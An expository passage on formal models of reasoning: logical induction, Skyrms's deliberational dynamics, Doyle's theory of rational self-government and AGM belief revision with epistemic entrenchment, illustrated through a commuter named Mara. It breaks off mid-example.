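Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute prices that pass the test for any deductive process. Because trades change smoothly with prices, one can always find prices at which a given trader makes no trades. Each day, their algorithm combines the orders of a growing number of traders into those of one "supertrader" and sets prices to counter them.

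The criterion alone implies that the price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make more than 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices also obey the axioms of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0. So a logical inductor approaches logical omniscience about what is provable, but only as time goes to infinity.

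Being right about every theorem eventually is not impressive by itself, because an agent could do it by pricing every claim at 0 and changing the price to 1 whenever a proof arrived. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. For any input n, one can prove it by running the program, which might take years. But once n is large enough, a logical inductor will give a high price, by day n at the latest, to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Otherwise, a trader could keep making money by buying the underpriced claims and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

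If no pattern is available, the prices settle on the right frequencies. For example, if no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, a sensible answer that the standard axioms rule out.

But the theorems only cover what happens eventually, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how long this takes are poor. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so the criterion does not constrain what an agent should believe about the 87,653rd digit today. They also call the algorithm impractical because it uses computing resources inefficiently and cannot choose which questions are worth thinking about.

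Mathematicians still treat logical induction as a leading idea about reasoning with limited computing power. *Math for AI safety* (2026) applies it to programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate can't act on strong evidence short of proof. With a logical inductor, it could become more confident while still searching for a proof. It would still need something else to determine how much confidence is enough, because a logical inductor contains only beliefs. The traders seek profit, but they serve to test the prices, and the agent that sets the prices has no desires or intentions.

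### Deliberating about one's own act

Thinking can also change an agent's beliefs about what it will do. As Mara weighs the train against the car, she may grow more confident that she will drive. Brian Skyrms built a model of decision around this in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). His agent begins in a "state of indecision", which is a probability for each act it might choose. The value of the status quo is the average of the acts' expected utilities, weighted by those probabilities. The agent then moves probability towards the acts whose expected utility is higher than that value, recalculates, and repeats.

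Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, sets out two conditions that Skyrms places on the rule for changing the probabilities of acts during deliberation. The rule may raise the probability of an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all acts better than the status quo. A state that further deliberation leaves unchanged is a deliberational equilibrium.

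Deliberating in rounds matters when leaning towards an act gives the agent information that changes the expected utilities. If they never changed, the agent could pick the best act immediately. In Newcomb's problem, a very good predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would also take a second box containing $1,000. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, supposes that the million is there with probability 0.9 if you take one box and 0.1 if you take both. If you are evenly undecided, you should be 0.5 confident that it is there. If you notice that you are now 80 per cent likely to take one box, your confidence should rise to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, even though you have only thought about what to do and have not looked in the box.

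In a game, deliberation can give players information about each other. Harper considers a game in which one player, Row, can comply with a demand or defy it, and the other, Column, can be aggressive or back down.

| | Column is aggressive | Column backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Row complies | Row 0.5, Column 1 | Row 0.5, Column 1 |
| Row defies | Row 0, Column 0 | Row 1, Column 0.5 |

Both players start out evenly undecided. Each knows this about the other, and knows that they both use one of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin dynamic:

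P_new(act) = P(act) × U(act) / U(status quo)

In round 1, complying and defying are each worth 0.5 to Row, so Row's probabilities stay the same. For Column, aggression is worth 0.5 and backing down is worth 0.75. The status quo is worth 0.625, so Column's probability of backing down rises to 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.625 = 0.6.

Row can work through Column's calculation and arrive at the same 0.6. In round 2, defying is therefore worth 0.6 to Row, and complying is still worth 0.5. The status quo is worth 0.55, and the probability of defying rises to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.55, or about 0.545. The process repeats in round 3 with the new numbers.

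| | Row defies | Column backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After round 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After round 2 | 0.545 | 0.692 |
| After round 3 | 0.624 | 0.782 |

By round 6 the probabilities are 0.895 and 0.982, and they keep moving towards certainty that Row will defy and Column will back down. Neither player has seen the other act. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's act is a best reply to the other's. Skyrms showed that when players know this much about each other, their deliberation can settle only at such an equilibrium.

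Skyrms also studied a rule that lets the modeller decide how cautiously an agent changes its mind. Let c(A) be the amount by which act A's expected utility exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives the rule as:

P_new(A) = (k × P(A) + c(A)) / (k + the sum of c for all acts)

The number k is the "index of caution". In one of Pacuit's examples, a player gives an act a probability of 0.2, and only that act is better than the status quo, by 0.16. After one round, the act's probability rises to 0.31 if k = 1, but only to 0.213 if k = 10. So k is a simple measure of fixity, but it applies equally to every act, and the model doesn't explain why one agent should be more cautious than another.

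Harper argues that this kind of deliberation can lead to the wrong act. In one of his games, player 1 can take a safe 0.6 or choose L or R. If player 1 chooses L or R, player 2 guesses which, and does better by guessing correctly. L gives player 1 a payoff of 1 if player 2 guesses L and 0 otherwise. R gives player 1 0.8 if player 2 guesses L and 0.2 if player 2 guesses R. When both players start evenly undecided, L and R are each worth only 0.5 to player 1, who therefore drifts towards the safe option. L and R remain equally likely, so player 2 never gets a reason to guess one over the other. Yet player 2 could reason that nobody would give up a certain 0.6 for R, which gives only 0.2 if player 2 guesses it correctly, and so should guess L. Player 1 could foresee this, choose L and get 1. Skyrms's rules don't capture this argument because they only adjust the probabilities the players started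 with.

These changes of belief are also hard to treat as ordinary learning. If Row learned about Column only through changes in Row's own leaning, using Jeffrey conditioning, the probability that Column backs down given that Row defies would have to stay the same from round to round. Harper calculates that fitting the results of rounds 2 and 3 would require this probability to be 1.2, which is impossible. Skyrms had expected some such difficulty. He wrote that in deliberation the new information comes from computation, not perception, and related his model to Good's dynamic probability.

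Some philosophers object that a deliberating agent shouldn't have probabilities for its own acts. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out and criticises two arguments for this view by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. One concerns betting. Suppose driving rather than taking the train is worth £3 to Mara, and someone offers her a ticket that pays £10 if she takes the train. If the ticket costs £6, she should buy it and take the train, since her £4 profit outweighs the £3. She should be just as willing to pay £96 for a ticket that pays £100, because the profit is the same. If her willingness to bet measured her confidence that she will take the train, that confidence would have to be at least 0.6 in the first case and at least 0.96 in the second, but her willingness to bet only shows how much she dislikes the train. The other argument is that such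 probabilities are useless, since Mara can choose by comparing the acts themselves.

Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects both kinds of argument. The betting argument is strong if a probability is by definition a betting rate. But if betting is only one way to measure confidence, it is a bad way to measure Mara's confidence about her own acts, because the bet gives her a reason to act differently. Her colleague could still ask how likely she is to drive, and "about 70 per cent" would be a good answer. As for usefulness, Skyrms's model uses these probabilities in cases like Newcomb's problem, where what the agent is likely to do is evidence about the world. They may well have no such use in an ordinary choice between a train and a car.

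Even if these probabilities make sense, they are not intentions. In a case called Death in Damascus, a man has to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and believes that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting in that city. The more he leans towards either city, the better the other looks, and Skyrms's model ends with the two equally likely. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that this may describe only what the man believes he will do, with no coin toss or other process to settle the matter. He would then have finished deliberating without forming an intention to go to either city. The model also keeps his utilities fixed, so he cannot come to want something different by deliberating.

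## How can a model let an agent revise any attitude at every step?

Deliberation in Skyrms's model changes only probabilities. Doyle's *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, written in 1987 and revised in 1988, describes a model in which a step of reasoning can add or remove an attitude of any kind.

The model grew out of a practical problem. In *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) asked how a computer program could avoid wasting time on useless inferences. He proposed that the program treat inference as a kind of action, and decide what to think about next the same way it decides what to do next. Such a program has to represent its own attitudes, and once it can do that, it can also decide to change them.

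### States and histories

Let D be the set of every attitude an agent could hold. A state S is a subset of D. If D had only three members, it would have 2³ = 8 subsets. A designer might rule out some subsets as possible states, such as any that contain both a belief and its opposite. A change of mind adds or removes attitudes, and its formal treatment is the same for beliefs, desires and intentions.

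Beliefs, desires and intentions each come in a plain form, which Doyle calls "absolute", and a comparative form. He calls comparative beliefs "likelihoods" and comparative intentions "priorities".

| | Absolute form | Comparative form |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Mara believes that the 8:00 runs | Likelihood: she thinks rain more likely than snow |
| Desire | She wants coffee | Preference: she would rather take the train than the car |
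| Intention | She intends to drop off a parcel | Priority: she intends to drop off the parcel before she buys a ticket |

Priorities matter because two intentions often conflict only until the agent decides which to act on first. Mara can't visit the depot and the ticket office at the same time, but she can visit one after the other.

The content of an absolute attitude is the set of possible worlds in which the thing believed, desired or intended is so. A world here includes the agent's own state as well as its surroundings, so Mara can have beliefs, wishes and plans about her own attitudes. The content of a comparative attitude is a ranking, which has to be transitive but, unlike Savage's ranking of acts, needn't cover every pair of options. Doyle distinguishes a missing comparison from a tie. A parent who is equally keen to please each of two children has ranked them level, while one who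 has never thought about the matter hasn't ranked them at all.

Doyle doesn't require the sequence of states to be deterministic, so two possible histories may agree up to some moment and then diverge. He expected his model to look unconventional to philosophers and economists, but he makes no assumption about how quickly attitudes change. Mara's taste for trains could last for a single state or for her whole history. An agent with Stigler and Becker's permanent tastes and an agent with new desires every minute are both special cases of the model. Only evidence about real agents can show which is closer to the truth.

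### Why goals should be open to change too

Doyle lets every attitude change partly because he thinks the purpose of reasoning is to reach a better view, not to collect conclusions. From "the 8:00 runs", Mara can validly infer "the 8:00 runs or the moon is made of cheese", but she could keep making such inferences without getting any closer to her meeting. She needs a view of her situation that makes the questions she cares about easy to answer. To reach one, she may have to make a guess that logic doesn't license and later abandon it, which a reasoner that only accumulates conclusions could never do.

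Doyle accepts that if steps of reasoning don't have to follow rules of logic, any change of mind could count as one. Doyle instead treats a step of reasoning as an action that changes the agent's own state, and calls it rational if no other available step has a higher expected utility. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because it depends on what the agent wants. In 1992, Doyle acknowledged that one may always be able to find preferences that make a given change of belief rational.

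Another reason is that decision theory takes options, probabilities and utilities as given. Mara could compare 9 with 6 only after she had thought of driving, noticed that the 8:00 might not run, and worked out how much she minded each result. In Doyle's terms, decision theory covers evaluating decisions but not formulating them. Decision analysts do help their clients with formulation, and Doyle noticed that some of their techniques closely resembled those of artificial intelligence researchers, though the two groups had hardly spoken to each other.

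Doyle also objects to the common view of reasoning as search, in which the agent looks through possible solutions for one that meets a fixed goal. Mara might begin this way, looking for a combination of train, bus and car that would get her to the next town by half past nine. Then she wonders whether she has to attend in person, and starts looking for ways to join the meeting from home. Next she realises that she only wanted to go because she needs an answer from one colleague, whom she could telephone. She has abandoned two searches, and someone who measured her progress within each would conclude that she had got nowhere.

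Doyle describes reasoning as a series of partial searches through different spaces, any of which the agent may replace at the next step. A search needs a test for success, and Mara's changed twice along the way, so it is hard to describe her reasoning as a single search through the space of all her possible states. Doyle thinks that using "search" so broadly would make every kind of movement a search.

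### From an intention to the next state

An agent in the model repeatedly selects the next intention to carry out, selects a method, and applies that method. This procedure covers thinking as well as outward action, since Mara can intend to make up her mind about the timetable as well as to lock the door. More elaborate versions add steps for forming new intentions and reordering old ones.

Agents can also act directly on a desire, without forming an intention. Doyle calls this wanton action. It can be rational, but a wanton agent with limited knowledge may take the first step towards one thing, then the first step towards another, and never complete either.

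Suppose Mara is in state Sₜ and has selected the intention x. Some next states would satisfy x and others would not. Doyle calls the set of those that would Γₜ:

Γₜ = {S : the move from Sₜ to S satisfies x}

The next state, Sₜ₊₁, must belong to Γₜ, which is a weak requirement. If x is Mara's intention to believe that no 8:00 train runs today, then Γₜ contains every possible state that includes this belief. Because the intention concerns only that belief, Γₜ may include a state in which she believes nothing else, having forgotten her address and the purpose of her journey.

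The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had met the same difficulty in describing physical actions, and called it the frame problem. A complete account of moving a block has to cover the few things that change and the endless list of things that don't. STRIPS, an early planning program, avoided this by listing only the statements that each action adds to or removes from the program's description of the world, and keeping all the others. Doyle saw this as a special case of an older philosophical idea, that people should revise their views as little as possible.

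But Mara can't carry over everything else unchanged. If she comes to believe that no 8:00 train runs, she has to stop believing that one does, and this may lead to other changes she didn't intend. Doyle calls these additional changes, which the agent makes to fit the intended one in, accommodation. His model separates them from the intended change, whereas an expected utility calculation treats all the effects of an act alike.

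The separation also allows an agent that prefers small changes to improve. Doyle wants the intended change to do as much good as possible and the accommodation to disturb as little else as possible. If caution were judged only by the total change, every improvement would count as incautious. Mara, for example, could decide to give up her career and still keep her beliefs about train times.

### Which permitted state is nearest?

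Doyle's definition of conservative change assumes that, at each moment, possible next states can be compared by how close they are to the present one. A change is conservative if it leads to a state in Γₜ and no other state in Γₜ is closer. The definition doesn't specify how to measure closeness, so every change is conservative if all states count as equally close, and no change is conservative if there is always a closer state.

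Doyle discusses two measures. Both use the differences between two states, written Sₜ △ X, which are the attitudes that belong to one of the states but not to the other. According to the first measure, X is at least as close to Sₜ as Y is if every difference between Sₜ and X is also a difference between Sₜ and Y:

Sₜ △ X ⊆ Sₜ △ Y

The other measure, which Harman calls the Simple Measure, counts the differences:

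|Sₜ △ X| ≤ |Sₜ △ Y|

Suppose again that Mara reaches the station and the departure board shows no 8:00 train. Until now she has held seven relevant attitudes:

- the belief that her timetable is current
- the belief that, if it is current, the 8:00 runs
- the belief that the 8:00 runs
- the belief that there is a 5:10 train home
- the belief that there is a 6:10 train home
- a preference for the train over the car
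- the intention to take the 8:00

She decides to believe the board. She must then drop her belief that the 8:00 runs, her intention to take it, and at least one of the two beliefs from which she inferred that it runs. Her beliefs about the evening trains come only from the timetable, so suppose she also has a standing rule to drop them if she stops trusting the timetable.

| What Mara gives up, besides the 8:00 and her intention to take it | Further losses | Total differences, including the new belief |
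|---|---|---|
| The belief that the timetable is current | Both evening trains | 6 |
| The belief that a current timetable means the 8:00 runs | None | 4 |
| Both of these beliefs | Both evening trains | 7 |
| Everything else | – | 8 |

Comparison by inclusion rules out the last two rows. Giving up both beliefs involves every change in the first row and one more, and giving up everything involves more still. Inclusion doesn't rank the first two rows, because each contains a change that the other lacks. Counting favors the second row, which has 4 changes to the first row's 6. For a finite set of attitudes like Mara's, a state with the fewest changes is always among the nearest by inclusion, so counting can only narrow the choice.

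In this case it favors the wrong option. Mara would go on trusting a timetable she pinned up in October, and would conclude that even a current timetable can't be relied on for the 8:00 train. The result also depends on her having happened to look up the evening trains. If she hadn't, the two options would tie at 4.

Doyle himself objects that both measures treat all beliefs equally. He had used a more complicated relative of the inclusion measure in an earlier program, and came to think it was satisfactory only where little depended on which belief was discarded. People hold on to Newton's laws more firmly than to a neighbour's gossip, which Doyle attributes to values they have learned or developed. He therefore proposes that the agent's own preferences about what to believe should determine which states are close. Mara would then compare the first two rows by asking which of the two beliefs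 she would rather keep. This requires a ranking of beliefs, which theories of entrenchment try to supply. It also requires a choice between her preferences before the change and those after it.

In 1992, Doyle argued that logic gives an agent no reason to be conservative about changing its beliefs, and that the reasons are economic. A belief is worth keeping if the agent expects to use it again and working it out a second time would take a lot of effort. Being true isn't enough, since an agent that stored every trivial truth would soon run out of memory. An agent may even do well to keep some useless beliefs, if finding them would take more effort than storing them. This argument supports a general reluctance to change, but it also implies that the reluctance should vary from belief to belief, which neither of the simple measures allows.

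### Building the decision while making it

Doyle uses the term "deliberation" for an agent's reasoning about its preferences as well as its beliefs. The agent gradually assembles a "decision situation", the set of attitudes it currently considers relevant to the choice, which may start out empty. It searches its attitudes for options, the likelihoods of their results, and preferences among those results. Whenever it adds an attitude to the set, it checks whether anything exceptional about the present case makes that attitude irrelevant.

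Mara might start by adding two options, the train and the car. She then adds her preference for the train, which rests on her love of reading. When she checks this preference, she remembers that she has had to stand on recent journeys, so she removes it. Nothing now favours either option, so she looks for something else that matters and finds the parcel, which she can deliver only if she drives. The decision situation now favours the car, and she has to decide whether to stop there.

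If the attitudes Mara has collected conflict, she can look for exceptions or use preferences about her preferences to discard some of them. If they are too few to settle the matter, she can look for more. Once they support an answer, Doyle suggests that she consider how risky it is, how many acceptable options remain, and whether anything she hasn't thought of yet is likely to overturn it. If she is delighted with the answer, she may hardly look at the alternatives, but if she dislikes it, she may keep looking for better arguments. This can be sensible, since more thought adds little to an excellent option, but it could also lead her to miss a flaw in her favourite plan.

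Doyle's thesis gives a more detailed version of the procedure. The program records the options and the reasons for and against them, and it can also record reasons against other reasons. In his example, a robot called Robbie is about to go through a door when a woman approaches. Robbie finds that chivalry is a reason to hold the door. But Robbie also has a policy of not acting from chivalry, because many women find it insulting. This policy counts against the chivalry reason, not against holding the door. With no valid reason left, Robbie keeps looking, finds that ordinary politeness is also a reason to hold the door, finds no objection to that reason, and holds the door.

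The procedure uses no numerical weights, because Doyle thought that reasons of different kinds often have no common scale. Without weights, a program needs another way to decide when to stop deliberating. The simplest rule, stopping as soon as some option has a valid reason for it and none against it, could accept the first idea to come up only because the program had considered nothing else. Doyle borrowed a remedy from Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who would not let his executives adopt a plan they all agreed on until they had argued about it. The program should likewise prefer an option that has survived at least one objection.

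The program can also deliberate about its own attitudes. A policy might detect that a certain desire leads only to frustration, and propose dropping it. The program weighs the proposal, and if it accepts, it forms an intention to drop the desire and carries it out. Doyle gave his own fondness for soft drinks as an example of a desire that might be dropped this way. He had tested several parts of the program but had no complete working version, and he guessed that keeping so many records would take about a hundred times as much memory as a traditional program. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody, including him, had explored how an agent should revise its values.

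### When is it rational to assume something?

If adopting a belief is an action, an agent can ask whether it is worth doing. Doyle gives the example of his own mornings, when he packs his car and tries to start it without first checking that it works. Suppose Mara does the same. Let b be the benefit of getting to her meeting, c the effort of packing the car and trying to start it, C the effort of fully checking the engine, electrics and transmission, and p the probability that the car works.

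| | The car works (p) | The car is broken (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that it works | b − c | −c − C |
| Check first | b − C | −C |

If Mara assumes that the car works and is wrong, she pays twice, because she packs it for nothing and then has to find the fault. The expected utilities are:

EU(assume) = pb − c − (1 − p)C

EU(check) = pb − C

Subtracting the second from the first leaves pC − c, so Mara should assume that the car works whenever pC > c. The benefit b cancels out because she gets it in either row if the car works. If packing costs 1 and checking costs 20, p only has to exceed 1/20, or 0.05. Doyle's table leaves out the packing she would still have to do after a successful check, but including it only lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 0.048.

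The threshold is so low because a mistake does Mara very little harm. Doyle notes that people avoid such assumptions when even a temporary error would be dangerous. Suppose a breakdown would make her miss the meeting, for a further loss of 100, whereas a check the night before would leave her time to arrange a lift. She should then make the assumption only if 20p − 1 − 100(1 − p) > 0, which means p must be above about 0.84.

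Doyle's calculation supports an assumption that the car will start, which Mara relies on until it proves false. He describes the choice in his table as one between believing and doubting, which is a stretch. At p = 0.1, the original calculation still favours the top row, although Mara thinks the car is nine times as likely to be broken as not. She has a good reason to turn the key and see what happens, but hardly one to be convinced that the car will start.

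Some researchers had proposed that an agent should assume whatever is probable enough. Doyle objects that trivial truths are maximally probable but mostly not worth thinking about. An agent also should not assume something just because it would be good if it were true, which is wishful thinking. In 1992, Doyle used an exam to show how wishful thinking differs from choosing beliefs sensibly. A wishful thinker compares passing with failing and decides to believe in passing because failing would be terrible. A sensible student instead compares the effects of believing and doubting, and may decide not to count on passing because a confident student would stop working.

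Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager used the second kind of reasoning. He compared the results of believing in God with those of doubting, and concluded that belief had infinite expected utility as long as God's existence was possible. But deciding to believe something doesn't ensure that the belief will last. Doyle suggests in his thesis that people find new convictions hard to keep because they adopt the belief without also adopting policies to defend it and give it weight in their decisions.

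Doing such calculations before every assumption would be impractical. Doyle therefore treats many everyday assumptions as decisions "compiled" in advance into rules. Mara decides once that cars that worked yesterday can be relied on today, and applies the rule every morning without recalculating. In most programs of the time, the designer did the calculations and the program followed the resulting rule. Doyle wanted agents to form such rules themselves, but reported in 1992 that there had been little direct work on how they might do so.

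### When no act is rational

An agent that can revise its preferences will often have gaps in them. Suppose Mara values a good train journey at 10 and a missed meeting at 0. She hasn't decided exactly how much she values driving, but puts it somewhere between 4 and 8. She is unsure how likely the 8:00 train is to run, and would accept any probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Going for the train then has an expected utility between 5 and 9. It is better than driving if the train is worth 9 and driving 4, but worse if the train is worth 5 and driving 8.

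Doyle counts an act as rational in such a state only if it is best on every set of compatible figures. Neither the train nor the car is, so Mara has no rational act. In 1992, Doyle proposed calling an act reasonable if it is best on at least one set of compatible figures. Both the train and the car pass this weaker test. If Mara could also take a bus, but was certain that it was worse than driving, the bus would fail. The test rules out bad options but doesn't determine which of the others to take.

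To choose, Mara would have to fill the gap, for example by provisionally treating the drive as worth 6 and the train's chance of running as 0.9. Doyle calls this the will to believe, after an essay by the philosopher William James. An agent whose attitudes conflict instead needs a will to cohere, which selects a consistent subset to act on and sets the others aside. In either case, the agent can then act rationally relative to the adjusted attitudes. But Mara's decision depends on how she fills the gap, since she would have driven if she had used 8 and 0.5.

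Doyle accepts that there may be several suitable adjustments, or none, and that there is no single ideal for how an inconsistent agent should act. He compares the agent to a society whose members disagree. A society can choose among many forms of government, each with its own advantages, and he sees no reason why a person should have only one good way to govern conflicting attitudes.

### When more thought makes the decision worse

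Suppose that Mara would take the train if she considered everything relevant. She first thinks about being able to read on the train, which puts it ahead by 2. Then she remembers that she will have to stand, which counts 3 against the train and puts the car ahead by 1. If she went on, she would remember that there is nowhere to park near the meeting, which counts 4 against the car and would put the train ahead by 3. If she has to leave after her second thought, she will make a worse choice than if she had stopped after her first.

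Chess programs have the same problem. A program may choose the best move when it looks four moves ahead, then reject it after looking five moves ahead. Doyle does not solve this problem. He concludes that an agent with more time or memory is less limited but not necessarily closer to the right answer, and he compares agents by how many of their preferences they take into account, not by how their choices turn out. He also suggests averaging over the situations an agent can expect to meet. More thought might then improve Mara's choices over a year of journeys, even though it leads to a worse choice on this one.

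A time limit can also change whether it is rational to deliberate. In Doyle's 1992 example, an agent can either work out which of two options is better or flip a coin. Suppose the right choice is worth 1, and a wrong or late choice is worth nothing. If working out the answer would take too long, doing so has an expected utility of 0, while flipping the coin has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent in a hurry may therefore be irrational if it doesn't flip the coin, even though flipping it would be irrational with unlimited time.

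### Deliberating about deliberation

Deciding whether to keep thinking takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. If each of these decisions needed another to control it, Mara would never finish deliberating and leave the house.

After every consideration, Doyle's 1980 program reflects on what to do next. This reflection is a second deliberation, with its own options and reasons. The program chooses the outcome by going through a fixed list, rather than deliberating a third time, and takes the first option that has a reason for it and none against it. The options, in order, are to examine another consideration, carry out some other unfinished part of the deliberation, decide, delay, or give up. Doyle thought it would be more elegant to handle this third level in the same way as the second, but he left that for later work.

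In 1992, Doyle defended stopping early by arguing that an agent usually knows less that would help it at each higher level of reflection. Mara may know a lot about trains and a little about how long she tends to dither, but probably nothing about how well she judges her own dithering. A good default at the first or second level will therefore often serve her better than further reflection. By stopping, an agent in effect makes all the higher decisions at once. Doyle proposed judging the choice to stop afterwards, counting it as rational if the resulting beliefs and preferences support it.

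This gives a standard for judging where an agent stopped, but not a procedure for finding the right place to stop. Doyle cites a proof by the economist Barton Lipman that a tower of such decisions is equivalent to a single decision at the bottom. The proof shows that the tower is coherent, but the single decision may be enormous or even impossible to compute.

Any working agent therefore has to rely on some rule that it doesn't examine at the time. This qualifies the idea that every attitude is open to revision at every step. Mara could review her habits of deliberation and decide to be quicker in future, but she would have to rely on some habit of deliberation during the review.

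## How do theories of belief revision rank beliefs by how hard they are to give up?

When the departure board lists no 8:00 train, Mara has to give up either her belief that her timetable is current or her belief that the 8:00 runs if the timetable is current. Choosing by counting the resulting changes gave the wrong answer, so Doyle wanted the agent to rank its beliefs instead. The best-known theory of how such a ranking should work is AGM, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* traces it to Alchourrón and Makinson's work on how legal codes change and Gärdenfors's work on how belief change relates to "if" sentences. The three published their joint theory in 1985.

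### Adding and removing a belief

In AGM, an agent's set of beliefs K equals Cn(K), the set of all logical consequences of K, so the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. This is the logical omniscience that made Savage unhappy with his own theory. The philosopher Isaac Levi made this assumption easier to accept by treating K as what Mara is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

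There are three ways to change K:

- Expansion, K + x, adds x and whatever then follows, so K + x = Cn(K ∪ {x}). It removes nothing, and the result may be contradictory.
- Contraction, K ÷ x, removes x, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply x.
- Revision, K * x, adds x and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity defines revision by the other two operations:

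K * x = (K ÷ ¬x) + x

To accept that the 8:00 isn't running, Mara first stops believing that it runs, then adds the belief that it doesn't. Conversely, the Harper identity, K ÷ x = (K * ¬x) ∩ K, defines giving up a belief in terms of revision. When Mara stops believing x, she keeps only the beliefs she would have kept if she had learned that x was false.

Contraction is the difficult operation because there is usually more than one way to do it. AGM's method is to list the largest parts of K that don't imply x, select the best of them, and keep only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. The theory doesn't specify which parts are best, but it sets conditions on the result.

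| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ x = Cn(K ÷ x) | The remaining beliefs include all their consequences |
| Inclusion | K ÷ x ⊆ K | Removing a belief adds none |
| Vacuity | If x ∉ K, then K ÷ x = K | Removing something the agent doesn't believe changes nothing |
| Success | If x is not a logical truth, then x ∉ K ÷ x | The agent really does stop believing x |
| Extensionality | If x and y are logically equivalent, then K ÷ x = K ÷ y | The wording of x makes no difference |
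| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ x) + x | Putting x back restores all the old beliefs |
| Conjunctive overlap | (K ÷ x) ∩ (K ÷ y) ⊆ K ÷ (x ∧ y) | A belief that survives the removal of x, and also that of y, survives the removal of "x and y" |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If x ∉ K ÷ (x ∧ y), then K ÷ (x ∧ y) ⊆ K ÷ x | If removing "x and y" costs the agent x, it also costs whatever removing x would have cost |

Recovery is the most disputed of these. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, because K also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and an AGM contraction leaves that conditional in place. The dispute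 matters less for revision. Mara removes "the 8:00 runs" only to add its opposite, so she never puts the old belief back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates* lists eight matching conditions for revision. The main ones are that K * x contains x, that K * x is consistent unless x contradicts itself, and that the agent adds x and gives up nothing if K doesn't contain ¬x. The requirement that K * x contain x is controversial because under it Mara must believe the departure board even if it has been wrong all week.

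The AGM postulates are much weaker than the usual description of AGM as a theory of minimal change suggests. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, describe an operation called amnesic revision. When new information is consistent with the agent's old beliefs, the agent adds it, but when it contradicts them, the agent forgets everything except the new information and its consequences. Mara would forget where she lived after reading the board, yet this operation satisfies every AGM postulate. Any protection for her other beliefs has to come from the way she ranks them.

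### Epistemic entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature explains a great deal, so an agent should normally keep it and give up a single report that conflicts with it. The notation x ≤ y means that y is at least as entrenched as x, and x < y means that y is more entrenched. Gärdenfors set five conditions on this order.

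| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z |
| Dominance | If x implies y, then x ≤ y |
| Conjunctiveness | x ≤ (x ∧ y) or y ≤ (x ∧ y) |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then x ∉ K exactly when x ≤ y for every y |
| Maximality | If y ≤ x for every y, then x is a logical truth |

Dominance makes the stronger claim the less entrenched one because giving up the weaker claim always means giving up the stronger one too. Mara can't stop believing that some train runs this morning and still believe that the 8:00 does, but she can give up her belief about the 8:00 by itself. Conjunctiveness holds for a similar reason, since she can't give up "x and y" without giving up x or y. Minimality puts everything she doesn't believe at the bottom, and Maximality reserves the top for logical truths. Together, the first three conditions imply that she can compare any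 two statements.

In 1988, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that these orders and AGM contractions are two descriptions of the same thing. Every order that meets the five conditions yields a contraction that satisfies all eight postulates, and every such contraction comes from an order of this kind. To find the order from the contractions, one asks what the agent would give up if it had to stop believing "x and y":

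x ≤ y exactly when x ∉ K ÷ (x ∧ y), or "x and y" is a logical truth

To find the contractions from the order, one uses a rule for which beliefs survive:

y ∈ K ÷ x exactly when y ∈ K and either x < (x ∨ y) or x is a logical truth

So if x is not a logical truth, Mara keeps y when x is less entrenched than "x or y". Since "x or y" is equivalent to "if x is false, then y is true", this means she keeps y when she believes that conditional more firmly than she believes x.

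*Mechanics and Mental Change* (Doyle 2013) prints this rule with "and" in place of "or", which must be a misprint. Because "x and y" implies x, by Dominance it can never be more entrenched than x, so under the misprinted rule no belief could survive the removal of an ordinary belief. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) and the Stanford Encyclopedia both have "or".

A simpler rule would keep y whenever y is more entrenched than x. The philosophers Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied this rule, called severe withdrawal, which avoids Recovery. But it links unrelated beliefs. The encyclopedia's example is a scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Under the simpler rule, she can give up at most one of these beliefs while keeping the other, because giving up the more entrenched one also removes the less entrenched one.

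### Which belief does Mara give up?

Let t be "the timetable is current", r "the 8:00 runs", and c "if the timetable is current, the 8:00 runs". Suppose Mara's order is:

t < r = (r or t) < c

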